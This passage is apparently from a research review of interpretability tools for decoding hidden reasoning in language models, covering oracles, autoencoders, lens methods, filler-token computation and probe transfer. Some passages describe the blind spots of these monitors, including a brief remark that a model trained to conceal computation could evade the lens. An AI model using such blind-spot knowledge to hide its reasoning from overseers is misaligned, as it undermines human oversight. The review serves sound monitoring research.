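A tool may name the right value because it inferred it from the surrounding text. If a state encodes "17 × 24", a capable oracle could multiply the numbers itself and report 408. The text-only baseline checks for this by giving another reader the text without the hidden states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all of their tests of the descriptions.

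Denamganaï made this comparison in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model had to rank a true account of each conversation above fluent alternatives with one or two altered claims. On the scale below, 0% is the language model's performance when given evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% is a perfect ranking.

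| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Full text of the conversation | 92–100% |
| Autoencoder's description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Logit lens | At most 7% |

Reading the text was bound to work better here, because every claim can be checked against the conversation and each description covers only one hidden state. A fairer test of these tools uses a fact that can't be determined from the text. Denamganaï therefore asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, and found out by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the hidden state, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and the other two tools revealed little about it.

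*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying the native language of an essay's writer, or the period of a book, from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. The investigator should therefore compare the descriptions against the strongest text reader available, since a weak one makes the tool look better than it is.

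The model's mistakes provide a better test for intermediate values. If the model is about to write 17 × 24 = 418, a tool that outputs 418 must have read it from the hidden state, because working from the question alone would give 408.

### Facts that are absent or unused

The investigator should also test the tool on states that don't contain the fact. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence without a side task, the target words almost never appeared in the lens. Tools that answer in sentences are more prone to false positives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an oracle that made up an explanation about memorable brand names when asked why an assistant had responded as it did to a question about electronic locks. For a carry digit, a suitable control is a state from before the model has read the numbers.

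Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses a fact present in its hidden state by swapping two concepts there. They measured how strongly the state pointed in each concept's direction, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The test follows the same logic as value replacement but changes a value that the model never wrote.

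The swaps also revealed facts that were present but unused. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked high in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

A value can also guide what the model writes without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke lines in about the right place, although no character count appeared in the lens. When asked for the count, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions.

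Another experiment shows why a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for unspoken intermediate facts and split each probe's direction into two parts. The part that the Jacobian lens could express made up only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping along it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping along the rest did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the first part fixed. So a probe can get most of its signal from parts of the state that have little direct effect on the answer.

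When the researchers used the same swap in many prompts, it worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other form, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them, so a failed swap of a carry digit doesn't show that the model ignores the carry.

Researchers can run similar tests with an autoencoder by editing its description of a hidden state, rebuilding a state from both the original and edited descriptions, and adding the difference between the two to the model's hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", but it worked only about half the time. Replacing the whole state with the rebuilt one had no effect in Opus 4.6.

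### Blind spots and confidence

In Bersia and Gaintseva's guessing game, an oracle read a fine-tuned model better after training on the original model than after training on the fine-tuned model's own hidden states. On the models that gave hints most freely, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%.

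Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to output it. The oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but never helped to answer a question. For the same reason, an oracle could fail to output an intermediate value that appears in every training trace.

You can also miss a fact by reading the wrong layer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the secret word 41% of the time from states three-quarters of the way through the layers, but only 6% of the time from states halfway through.

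They also tested whether an oracle's confidence matches how often it is right. Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 was useless on all four oracles. In one pair of examples, the oracle gave 100% to both a correct and an incorrect answer. Asking the same question 20 times worked better. The most common answer came up in 75% of the samples in the correct case and in 10% in the incorrect one.

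If the investigator can list the possible answers, scoring each one directly works best. This raised accuracy on every oracle, more than doubling it in one case, partly because generic words such as "secret" could no longer be chosen instead of the right answer. The method suits digits, since there are only ten. But it always picks one of the candidates, even when none is present, and the test didn't cover that case because every model had a hidden word. Before trusting the confidence scores, an investigator should check that they drop when the state contains no digit.

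### Invented details and how to reduce them

Autoencoder descriptions often contain details that the text contradicts. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several nearby positions were more often true, and that claims about the general topic were more reliable than names or quotations. The unreliability of names and quotations is a problem for research on stored values, which depends on specific details.

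Denamganaï proves that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true descriptions. If the verbalizer always wrote "odd" for "even" and the reconstructor reversed the swap, the score would stay the same, but those descriptions would mislead readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a private code in practice, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

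However, false content can survive such rewording. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders that started from deliberately implausible descriptions, such as a claim that a recipe is about dogs. They reached nearly the same reconstruction score as ordinary autoencoders, though they made only about a tenth as many plausible claims. The share of plausible claims also fell during training in the ordinary autoencoders, from 21% to 7.6%.

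To improve the method, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer states from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions. They also rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, but only for the last 50 rounds of training, because rewarding accuracy throughout had made the descriptions vague. Claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on other tests except in detecting concepts that the researchers had injected. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, so it may not make claims about unwritten values more reliable.

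Longer training didn't always help either. Descriptions of how the model was solving a math problem improved over the first 100 of 500 rounds and then got worse, although the reconstruction score kept rising. Apparently, a description can become better for reconstructing the state while losing the information an investigator needs.

To reduce computation on long traces, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the hidden states over a stretch of text and described the average. Averaging helped reveal when a model had made up a fact, because the signal was present throughout the made-up passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up in the hidden states mainly at the start of the reply. Averaging would probably also obscure a carry digit that matters for only one step.

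## Decoding computation over filler tokens

In ordinary reasoning text, a position where the model writes "408" usually also holds 408 in its hidden states, so it is hard to tell whether later positions use the written token or the hidden states. Filler tokens remove this ambiguity when the text between a question and its answer is the same row of dots for every problem, because any information there about a particular problem must then be in the hidden states.

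In a typical experiment, the researcher tells the model to answer immediately, places dots or the numbers from 1 to 100 after the question, and compares accuracy with and without this filler.

### From no benefit to an untrained one

Filler tokens did not help the models tested in 2023. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit when they replaced a model's reasoning with dots, and Sachan (2023) found none for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*.

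Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens. They trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters on 3SUM, where it has to decide whether any three short groups of digits in a list add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 01, 73 and 36 qualify because 0 + 7 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 6 both equal 10. On lists of 12 groups, the model scored 100% with dots as filler. A model without dots scored 66%, close to guessing, despite training five times as long.

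The task suits filler because its parts don't depend on each other. Each dot can add one pair of groups in one layer and check for a matching third in the next. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found a match. But the model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples contained written reasoning that split the problem into these independent parts. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on longer lists, and training with written steps that depended on each other failed in eight of nine runs.

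To check that the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version of the task that needs no filler, 2% of the dots were enough, so the rise on the harder version reflects what the frozen layers had stored.

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, 2024) applied the logit lens to a model of the same design. In the first two layers, the lens showed numbers from the reasoning. In the last layer, a dot ranked first, and the missing reasoning token often ranked second. Picking the highest-ranked token other than a dot at every step produced readable reasoning.

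This is weak evidence about hidden computation. The procedure feeds each chosen token back to the model, and half of the training examples contained written reasoning, so the model may have switched to writing out its reasoning. The model may also not have needed the dots, because the lists had only seven groups and Pfau and colleagues' model could solve lists of six without filler. A commenter on the blog version added that training had replaced each reasoning token with exactly one dot, and so did not push the model to rearrange its computation.

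Some frontier models now benefit from filler tokens without any such training. Greenblatt reported this for math problems in 2025, and *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) extended the result to questions that require combining several facts. One two-step question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Adding a count to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step ones. Repeating the question worked about as well as filler.

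The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but the model may sometimes have reasoned without the service returning the reasoning.

The steps in each of these questions have to be solved in order, and filler tokens add no serial depth, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also points out. But two or three lookups can fit within the layers of a large model. Filler tokens may make each lookup more reliable without allowing a longer chain. Every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four-step questions.

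### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table shows accuracy with and without filler for six of the models.

| Model | Multistep arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
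|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The largest gain in the study, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. Contrary to the instructions, the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs. The researchers discarded those outputs, and the rest were probably for easier problems.

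Nearly all of the 17 kinds of filler tested, including prime numbers, animal names, US states and the word "pause", helped Opus 4.5. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. In Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut multiplication accuracy from 90.6% to zero because they made the model abandon the short answer format. An investigator should therefore read some of the outputs before attributing a change in accuracy to hidden computation.

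Filler can also help with a second task. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 44.5% of odd products with filler, up from 33.5% without it, and its accuracy on the other problems didn't fall. Filler made no significant difference when the rule involved division by 3 or 7.

Repeating "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, but repeating it before the question raised accuracy only to 73.4%. This difference is expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, since those positions can attend only to earlier text.

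But a masking test on Qwen3-235B shows that filler can help in some other way. Without worked examples, counting raised the model's multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%. Those positions had no access to the numbers in the question, so the model can't have used them to do the multiplication. The researchers suggest that filler may help by changing how the model distributes its attention or by shifting the answer's position.

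They also studied the hidden states of Qwen3-235B on a task of counting variables in code, where filler made of animal names improved accuracy more than filler made of Fibonacci numbers. Probes on the average hidden state of the filler predicted the answer with up to 70% accuracy for animal names, compared with 57% without filler and 20% for guessing. Copying early-layer states from the animal filler into the Fibonacci run recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the benefit starts in early layers. However, replacing the early states of every filler token is close to replacing the filler text itself, so this patch would recover most of the difference no matter which layers did the useful computation.

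### Four tasks with known intermediate values

An accuracy gain doesn't show what the filler positions hold. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) investigated this in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks with known intermediate values and put filler in both the question and five worked examples.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
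|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death + 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten + that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2·bec − 21; find 2·cad − 29 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations, so its result isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's. The equations also included variables that the answer didn't need. On the sum of two facts, the counting filler changed DeepSeek's answer from wrong to right on 135 of the 1,500 questions (9%), but it also changed enough answers from right to wrong that the net gain was small.

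Dots, numbers and letters in order helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped about 10 points less on the one-fact task. Filler before the question didn't help. A third model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

In a real trace the model writes the tokens itself, so Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, generate its own filler. Kimi followed the format in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

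### From the question through the filler to the answer

The researchers first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. At layer 40, about two-thirds of the way through the model, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, the question's share fell to 3–4%, while the filler received 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to earlier filler. This suggests that they relay information from the question to the answer position, but attention weights can't show what that information is.

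They then used the logit lens to look for the values in sums of two facts. For tungsten and carbon, these are 74, 6 and 80. At every layer and position, they checked how often the top-ranked number was the right one. With 10 dots, the best places on correctly answered questions were:

- **First addend:** the label "Filler:" just after the question, at layer 50 (78.7% of questions).
- **Second addend:** one of the dots, at layer 51 (57.8%).
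- **Sum:** the answer position, at layer 59 (88.5%).

The Jacobian lens showed the same three places. Both addends became readable at about the same depth but at different positions, and the sum appeared several layers higher. This arrangement could let a model retrieve two facts in parallel and then combine them in a single pass. Without filler, the sum was still readable at the answer position, but the addends appeared more weakly and not in separate places.

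### Transplanting cached states

To test whether the answer depends on these states, the researchers ran the model on two matched problems, a donor and a target. They copied the donor's cached keys and values into the target's run, but only at the filler positions. Because the filler tokens are the same dots in both runs, any effect of the copying comes from what the model had computed. This avoids a problem with Kudo and colleagues' patches, where the hidden states also contained the written numbers.

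In the one-fact task, donor and target added the same number to different facts. Before the transplant, the donor's answer ranked 96th among the target's possible next tokens. Transplanting 100 dots raised it to 11th. The model then gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where the donor had been right and the target wrong.

The result was similar for equations, where the model has to calculate the value. The donor's answer rose in rank from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but to the donor's answer in only 6%.

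The most specific test used sums of two facts with 50 dots. Donor and target shared the second element and differed in the first, as in tungsten plus carbon and silicon plus carbon. The researchers listed the positions where the logit lens showed the first addend in at least 15% of questions, and transplanted those positions and the rest separately:

| Positions transplanted | Number | Rise in the donor answer's rank | Donor's answer given |
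|---|---|---|---|
| All filler | 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| Where the first addend was readable | 12 | 65 places | 4.4% |
| All others | 41 | 12 places | 0% |

Twelve positions therefore produced 93% of the full effect (65/70). When the second addend differed instead, 16 positions produced 85%. General disruption can't explain this, because it wouldn't favor the donor's answer, and the other 41 positions would have caused more disruption than the 12.

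Still, most of these swaps are partial. The full transplant moved the donor's answer from 88th place to 18th, a large change in rank that leaves it an unlikely output. By comparison, Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned model gave the predicted answer 74% of the time after an edit to a written digit. One probable reason for the transplant's weaker effect is that the answer position could still read the original facts in the target's question. Transplanting the filler while blocking the answer's attention to the question would test this.

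### An unsupervised decoding pipeline

The lens readings above required knowing the right values in advance. Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that looks for unknown ones:

1. Record the hidden state at every layer and filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the layers. For each token, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position over all questions in the set. This removes tokens that rank high whatever the question, such as formatting.
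3. Add up what remains over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list, with its scores but without the question or the answer, to another language model. This judge names the values that it thinks the model was working with and ranks some alternatives.

As a formula, the total for token v on question e is

score(v) = Σ [P(v | e, layer, position) − average of P(v | layer, position)],

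where the sum covers the upper layers and all filler positions. In one example, the list began with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5" a little further down. This points to boron (5) and neptunium (93).

The table shows how often the right value was among the top two, for questions that the model answered correctly. For sums of two facts, both addends had to be in the top two. When no judge was used, the researchers looked only at the number tokens in the list, or at the word tokens for the letter task. Haiku 4.5 is a smaller Claude model than Sonnet 4.6.

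| Task and model | No judge | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The method needs no training or labeled examples, but in the addition tasks the judge was told whether to give one number or two. An auditor who didn't know what kind of value to expect would probably do worse. In the letter task, telling the judge to look for a city raised its accuracy on capitals by up to 13 points.

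Subtracting the average can also remove what the investigator wants to find. With counting filler, small numbers rank high in every run, so the subtraction lowered the share of questions on which Haiku's top ten contained both addends from 90.6% to 79.1%. With 10 dots, the subtraction instead raised Sonnet's accuracy on sums of two facts from 73.8% to 82.4%. An investigator looking for digits should use dots, or check the results without the subtraction.

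### What the judge adds

A judge could score well by guessing values that are common in the task. Giving it the list from a different question ruled this out, since accuracy fell to about 1%. Two further controls changed the list itself for sums of two facts, with Sonnet as the judge:

| What the judge saw | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Only the numbers | 36.4% | 73.1% |
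| The full list, with random numbers in place of the true addends | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| No judge, top two numbers | 35.2% | 74.1% |

When the judge saw only the numbers, it did no better than reading off the top of the list. Its advantage therefore comes from the words, such as the names of elements. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects numbers from the list rather than generating its own.

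The third row only partly supports that. With both true addends removed, the judge still named them for 39% of DeepSeek's questions, slightly more often than direct reading did when they were present. The judge could have inferred them from the element names, since boron's atomic number is 5, or by subtracting one addend from the sum. So when the judge reports a 5, the model may have represented the element but not yet its atomic number. For research on encoding, the rates without a judge are therefore safer to use.

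The equations avoid the problem because their variables have meaningless names, and the judges added almost nothing on them. In the example from the first table, the values are, in order, 50, 100, 79, 158 and the answer, 129. The third value, which the model has to compute before it can use the second equation, was among the top five numbers in 95% of questions. The fourth was among them in 86% and the answer in 65%, but the starting value in only 22%, although it was written in the prompt. When the third value didn't rank first, the fourth usually did. The filler states seem to hold mainly values the model has computed rather than copies of values in the prompt.

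### Failed sums after successful lookups

The same readings can show which step failed when a model answers wrongly. When the models got sums of two facts wrong with 10 dots, they had usually retrieved both facts and then failed to add them. Both addends were among DeepSeek's top two numbers in 55% of wrongly answered questions, compared with 34% of correctly answered ones. For Kimi, the figures were 82% and 72%. The correct sum was in DeepSeek's top two for only 2% of its wrong answers, compared with 22% of its right ones.

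The informative result is that the addends were on the list even when the answer was wrong. The higher figures for wrong answers don't mean that the models recalled the facts better, because the sum was missing from the list, which left more room for the addends. A model about to write the wrong number would be expected to show little sign of the right one.

The results for capitals were different. DeepSeek's list contained the right city in 58% of correct cases and 48% of wrong ones, while Kimi's contained it in 58% of correct cases and 42% of wrong ones. Some of the errors apparently began when the model looked up the city.

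### Filler and written steps compared

Brauer and colleagues compared how DeepSeek V3 lays out the values in the equations when it has no filler, when it has 25 filler dots, and when it can write out its steps. They combined 500 questions for each condition.

Without filler, every value in the chain was decodable at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots as filler, the values kept this order across layers but were spread over the filler positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value became decodable just before the model wrote it, which Kudo and colleagues also found in smaller models.

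The difference is consistent with the limit on serial depth. After writing 79, the model can use every layer again for the next step, but if 79 exists only in a dot's states, the rest of the chain has to fit into the layers above. Filler seems to give the model more token positions for its usual single-pass computation. However, the researchers based this comparison on how the combined readings looked for one task, and they don't claim that the two computations use different algorithms.

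### Where the decoding may fail

All four tasks have intermediate values with short names, and the models had no incentive to hide them. The pipeline finds only what the logit lens can turn into vocabulary tokens. A goal, or a set of weighed possibilities, may not match any token. Even a number can be missed. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, a character count guided line breaks but didn't appear in their lens. A model trained to conceal its computation might also spread it over directions the lens doesn't read, but nobody has tested the pipeline on such a model.

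Decoding also requires access to hidden states, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which showed some of the clearest gains from filler. For DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the researchers used copies with weights compressed to four bits. They got similar results when they repeated the two-fact analysis on a higher-precision copy of DeepSeek.

The procedure would need to be modified for ordinary reasoning text. The subtraction in the second stage works because the tenth dot is at the same place in every prompt, but the tenth word of one trace does not correspond to any particular word in another. The written words would also fill the top of the list. An investigator could remove every token that already appears in the trace or is about to appear, then check whether the remaining values predict anything the model does later.

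## Testing whether the same state is encoded the same way across problems

A probe that finds a carry digit in one trace is useful for other traces only if the model encodes the carry the same way there. In the shifted Catalan example, an investigator who works out the code once can read every later list if the function always subtracts ten, but has to work it out again for each problem if the number changes.

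An encoding can be consistent over three ranges:

- **Within one solution:** a carry of 2 looks the same in the first and third lines of a long multiplication.
- **Across problems of one type:** a carry of 2 looks the same in 8493 × 7 and 5164 × 6.
- **Across types of problem:** a carry of 2 in a multiplication looks the same as the 2 hours carried over when adding up minutes.

A model can encode a state the same way across problems but not across steps. For example, it might encode carries one way at the third step of every multiplication and another way at the eighth.

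### From labels to swaps

The test has four steps:

1. Label the true state at each step with a program that follows the calculation.
2. Fit a readout, such as a linear probe, on one set of problems and test it on later steps, new problems or another type of problem.
3. Check that shared wording doesn't explain the result.
4. Swap the state between two problems and see whether the output changes as the program predicts.

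The choice of label limits which comparisons are possible. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the number of open brackets as the label for bracket-matching problems, a truth value for logic problems, and the operation (addition, subtraction or multiplication) for school math. Each label exists in only one type of problem, so it can't be used to compare types. The model must also track what the program tracks, and the shortcut errors in long multiplication showed that it doesn't always do this.

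Shared wording can make a readout appear to transfer. Researchers often take each type of reasoning from a different benchmark. A probe for the type of reasoning can then succeed by recognizing the benchmark, as *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Qwen models, probes trained on math and exam questions were 81% accurate on trivia questions. But the researchers put the same framing templates around the training and trivia questions, so the probes may have recognized the templates.

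A probe can also fail to transfer between problems that encode the state the same way. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made ten copies of each math question that differed only in the last digit of one number, then subtracted the copies' average hidden state from each copy's to remove what the question contributed. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could then identify the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models, even for questions unlike those in its training set. Without the subtraction, an ordinary probe was right only 12–27% of the time, where chance is 10%. The questions therefore shared a code for the digit, but differences between them hid it from the ordinary probe.

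Swapping shows whether the model uses the shared code. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the swap as

h′ = P · h(source) + (I − P) · h(base),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the directions thought to encode the state, and I is the identity matrix. The base problem keeps everything else. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

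In one of their examples, the state is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A good test distinguishes a swap that transfers this position from one that transfers the option's letter. The base question has options labeled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question has options labeled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If the swap transfers the position, the model should change its answer from C to A. If the model answers D, the swap has transferred the letter instead.

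Merin used swaps with directions learned from other problems. The prompts asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city, so the model had to identify the country without writing it. Swapping the country's directions at an early position produced the predicted answer 79 percentage points more often than swapping random directions did. This is good evidence that the model encodes the country the same way across problems of this type. At the last token, a probe could identify the country at least 92% of the time in the later layers, but swapping the country's directions there had no effect.

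### An automaton in a small transformer

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Zhang, Du and colleagues studied tasks in which every state has a known label. The simplest is addition modulo 60, which works like minutes on a clock. Given the inputs 50, 20 and 35, the model writes the running totals 50, 10 and 45. In the main task, which also has 60 possible states, each input is a rearrangement of five objects, and the state is the combined rearrangement so far. The researchers trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small architecture on sequences of 2 to 20 inputs.

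At each step, the model must combine the next input with the last state it wrote. These form 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible pairs, and 60 of them lead to each state. On the clock, for example, adding 20 to 50 and adding 7 to 3 both lead to 10. A finite state automaton is a machine defined by a list of states and a rule that gives the next state for every pair of state and input.

Activation patching showed that feed-forward steps did most of the computation. The first layer's feed-forward step processed the next input, and attention heads carried the result to the position of the last written state. The feed-forward steps of the last three layers then produced the new state at that position. The final layer alone supplied 72% of the increase in the new state's score.

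A feed-forward step consists of many neurons, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream when active. Zhang and colleagues assigned 90% of the final layer's neurons to a state, based on which pairs activated them most. Their threshold for a match was loose, though well above chance, and only 15.5% of the final layer's neurons matched a state perfectly.

They then compared the sets of neurons that different prompts activated. If N(p) is the set for prompt p, the overlap between two prompts is

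overlap = |N(p) ∩ N(p′)| / |N(p) ∪ N(p′)|.

The compression score is this overlap for two prompts that lead to the same state. The distinction score is one minus the overlap for two prompts that lead to different states. If one prompt activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share three of the five active neurons, so the overlap is 0.6. A perfect automaton would score 1 on both measures, and the model averaged 0.991. Results were similar for two other tasks with 60 states and for a larger model.

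Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has recovered the automaton. The scores show that different histories leading to the same state activate almost the same neurons. But these neurons are in the layers that choose the next token, which is the name of the state. Prompts that lead to the same token are likely to produce similar activations there, however the model arrived at it. The scores are therefore better evidence of how the model prepares to write a state than of how it stores one for later use.

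They compared prompts at the same step, so the scores also don't measure consistency within one solution. In a separate analysis, they selected the most active neurons at each step. About 80% of these belonged to the right state's group, but they made up only 25% of that group. The researchers suggest that the neurons for a state vary between steps. But the percentages imply that the groups were about three times as large as the selection, so the selected neurons could hardly have made up more than a third of a group. Comparing the same state at two different steps would be a better test.

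Models don't always treat two histories the same way when both lead to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this using a model's outputs, checking whether it allows the same continuations after both histories. On this measure, called compression, a model trained on synthetic Othello games scored 0.98, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

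### Skipped steps, wrong states and longer sequences

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on traces with some states missing. In these models, probes at the last position could recover the next state and the two after it. When the researchers suppressed the next state, the one after it became almost impossible to recover. The model apparently still computed the skipped state and used it in later layers.

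They then put wrong states into the written trace. Errors before the last written state had almost no effect, but an error in the last one reduced accuracy on the next state to 1.7%. This is roughly what should happen if the model uses the last written state, because in these tasks a wrong state always leads to a wrong next state.

Training the model on traces with such errors raised its accuracy to 89.6%. The retrained model seems to get the correct state from the hidden states one position earlier, where it had computed that state before the wrong token appeared. When the researchers blocked attention to that position in the final layer, a probe could no longer read the correct next state. Training had therefore switched the model's source for the state from the written token to those earlier hidden states.

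Longer sequences were a greater problem. A model trained on up to 20 inputs scored 98% on 21 inputs, 53% on 23 and 0% on 30. The active neurons also matched the correct states less well beyond the trained length. An encoding that is consistent over 20 steps may therefore stop being consistent in a longer trace.

Another model may also track the same state differently. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that models trained on a similar rearrangement task learned one of two mechanisms. Only one of these first uses an easily computed property to narrow down the answer.

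### Probes that transfer between 25 tasks

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) tested transfer in two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The 25 tasks covered six types of reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and tracking objects that change places.

They ran each question with two prompts, one asking for written reasoning and one asking for only the answer. They copied the hidden state at each reasoning token to the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. They labeled the state "recovering" if the model then reached the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. In the layer they report for Llama, 17% of states were recovering.

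A linear probe then had to predict this label from the hidden state. The probe predicts whether a state would help the answer-only run, but not which value the state contains. The researchers report AUROC, another name for AUC, so a score of 0.71 means the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen failed one 71% of the time.

| What the probe was tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
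|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Another task of the same reasoning type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different reasoning type | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Another task, after training on shuffled labels | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The last row controls for position, since states early in a trace recover the answer more often. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so a probe could learn only how often states at each position recover the answer. Position explained very little of the transfer.

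For each model, the probe scored above 0.5 (chance) in 587 of the 600 pairs of different tasks. This count is limited evidence, because even a score of 0.51 counts as above chance and the pairs are not independent, since each task appears in 48 of them. The average scores are more informative and show that the probe often ranks states wrongly on another task.

Even perfect transfer wouldn't establish a common code for intermediate values. A state that contains 408 and a state that contains "Tuesday" can both be recovering, and the probe only has to detect something that useful states share. For example, some states might make the model write a few steps before answering, and others might come just before the answer appears in the reasoning. A probe could learn to recognize either kind without reading any value.

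Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a direction for each question from its recovering and failed states. Pointing the answer-only prompt's last state in this direction raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written reasoning. But they had used the correct answer to label the states, so each direction could contain information about that answer. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy was 46% again.

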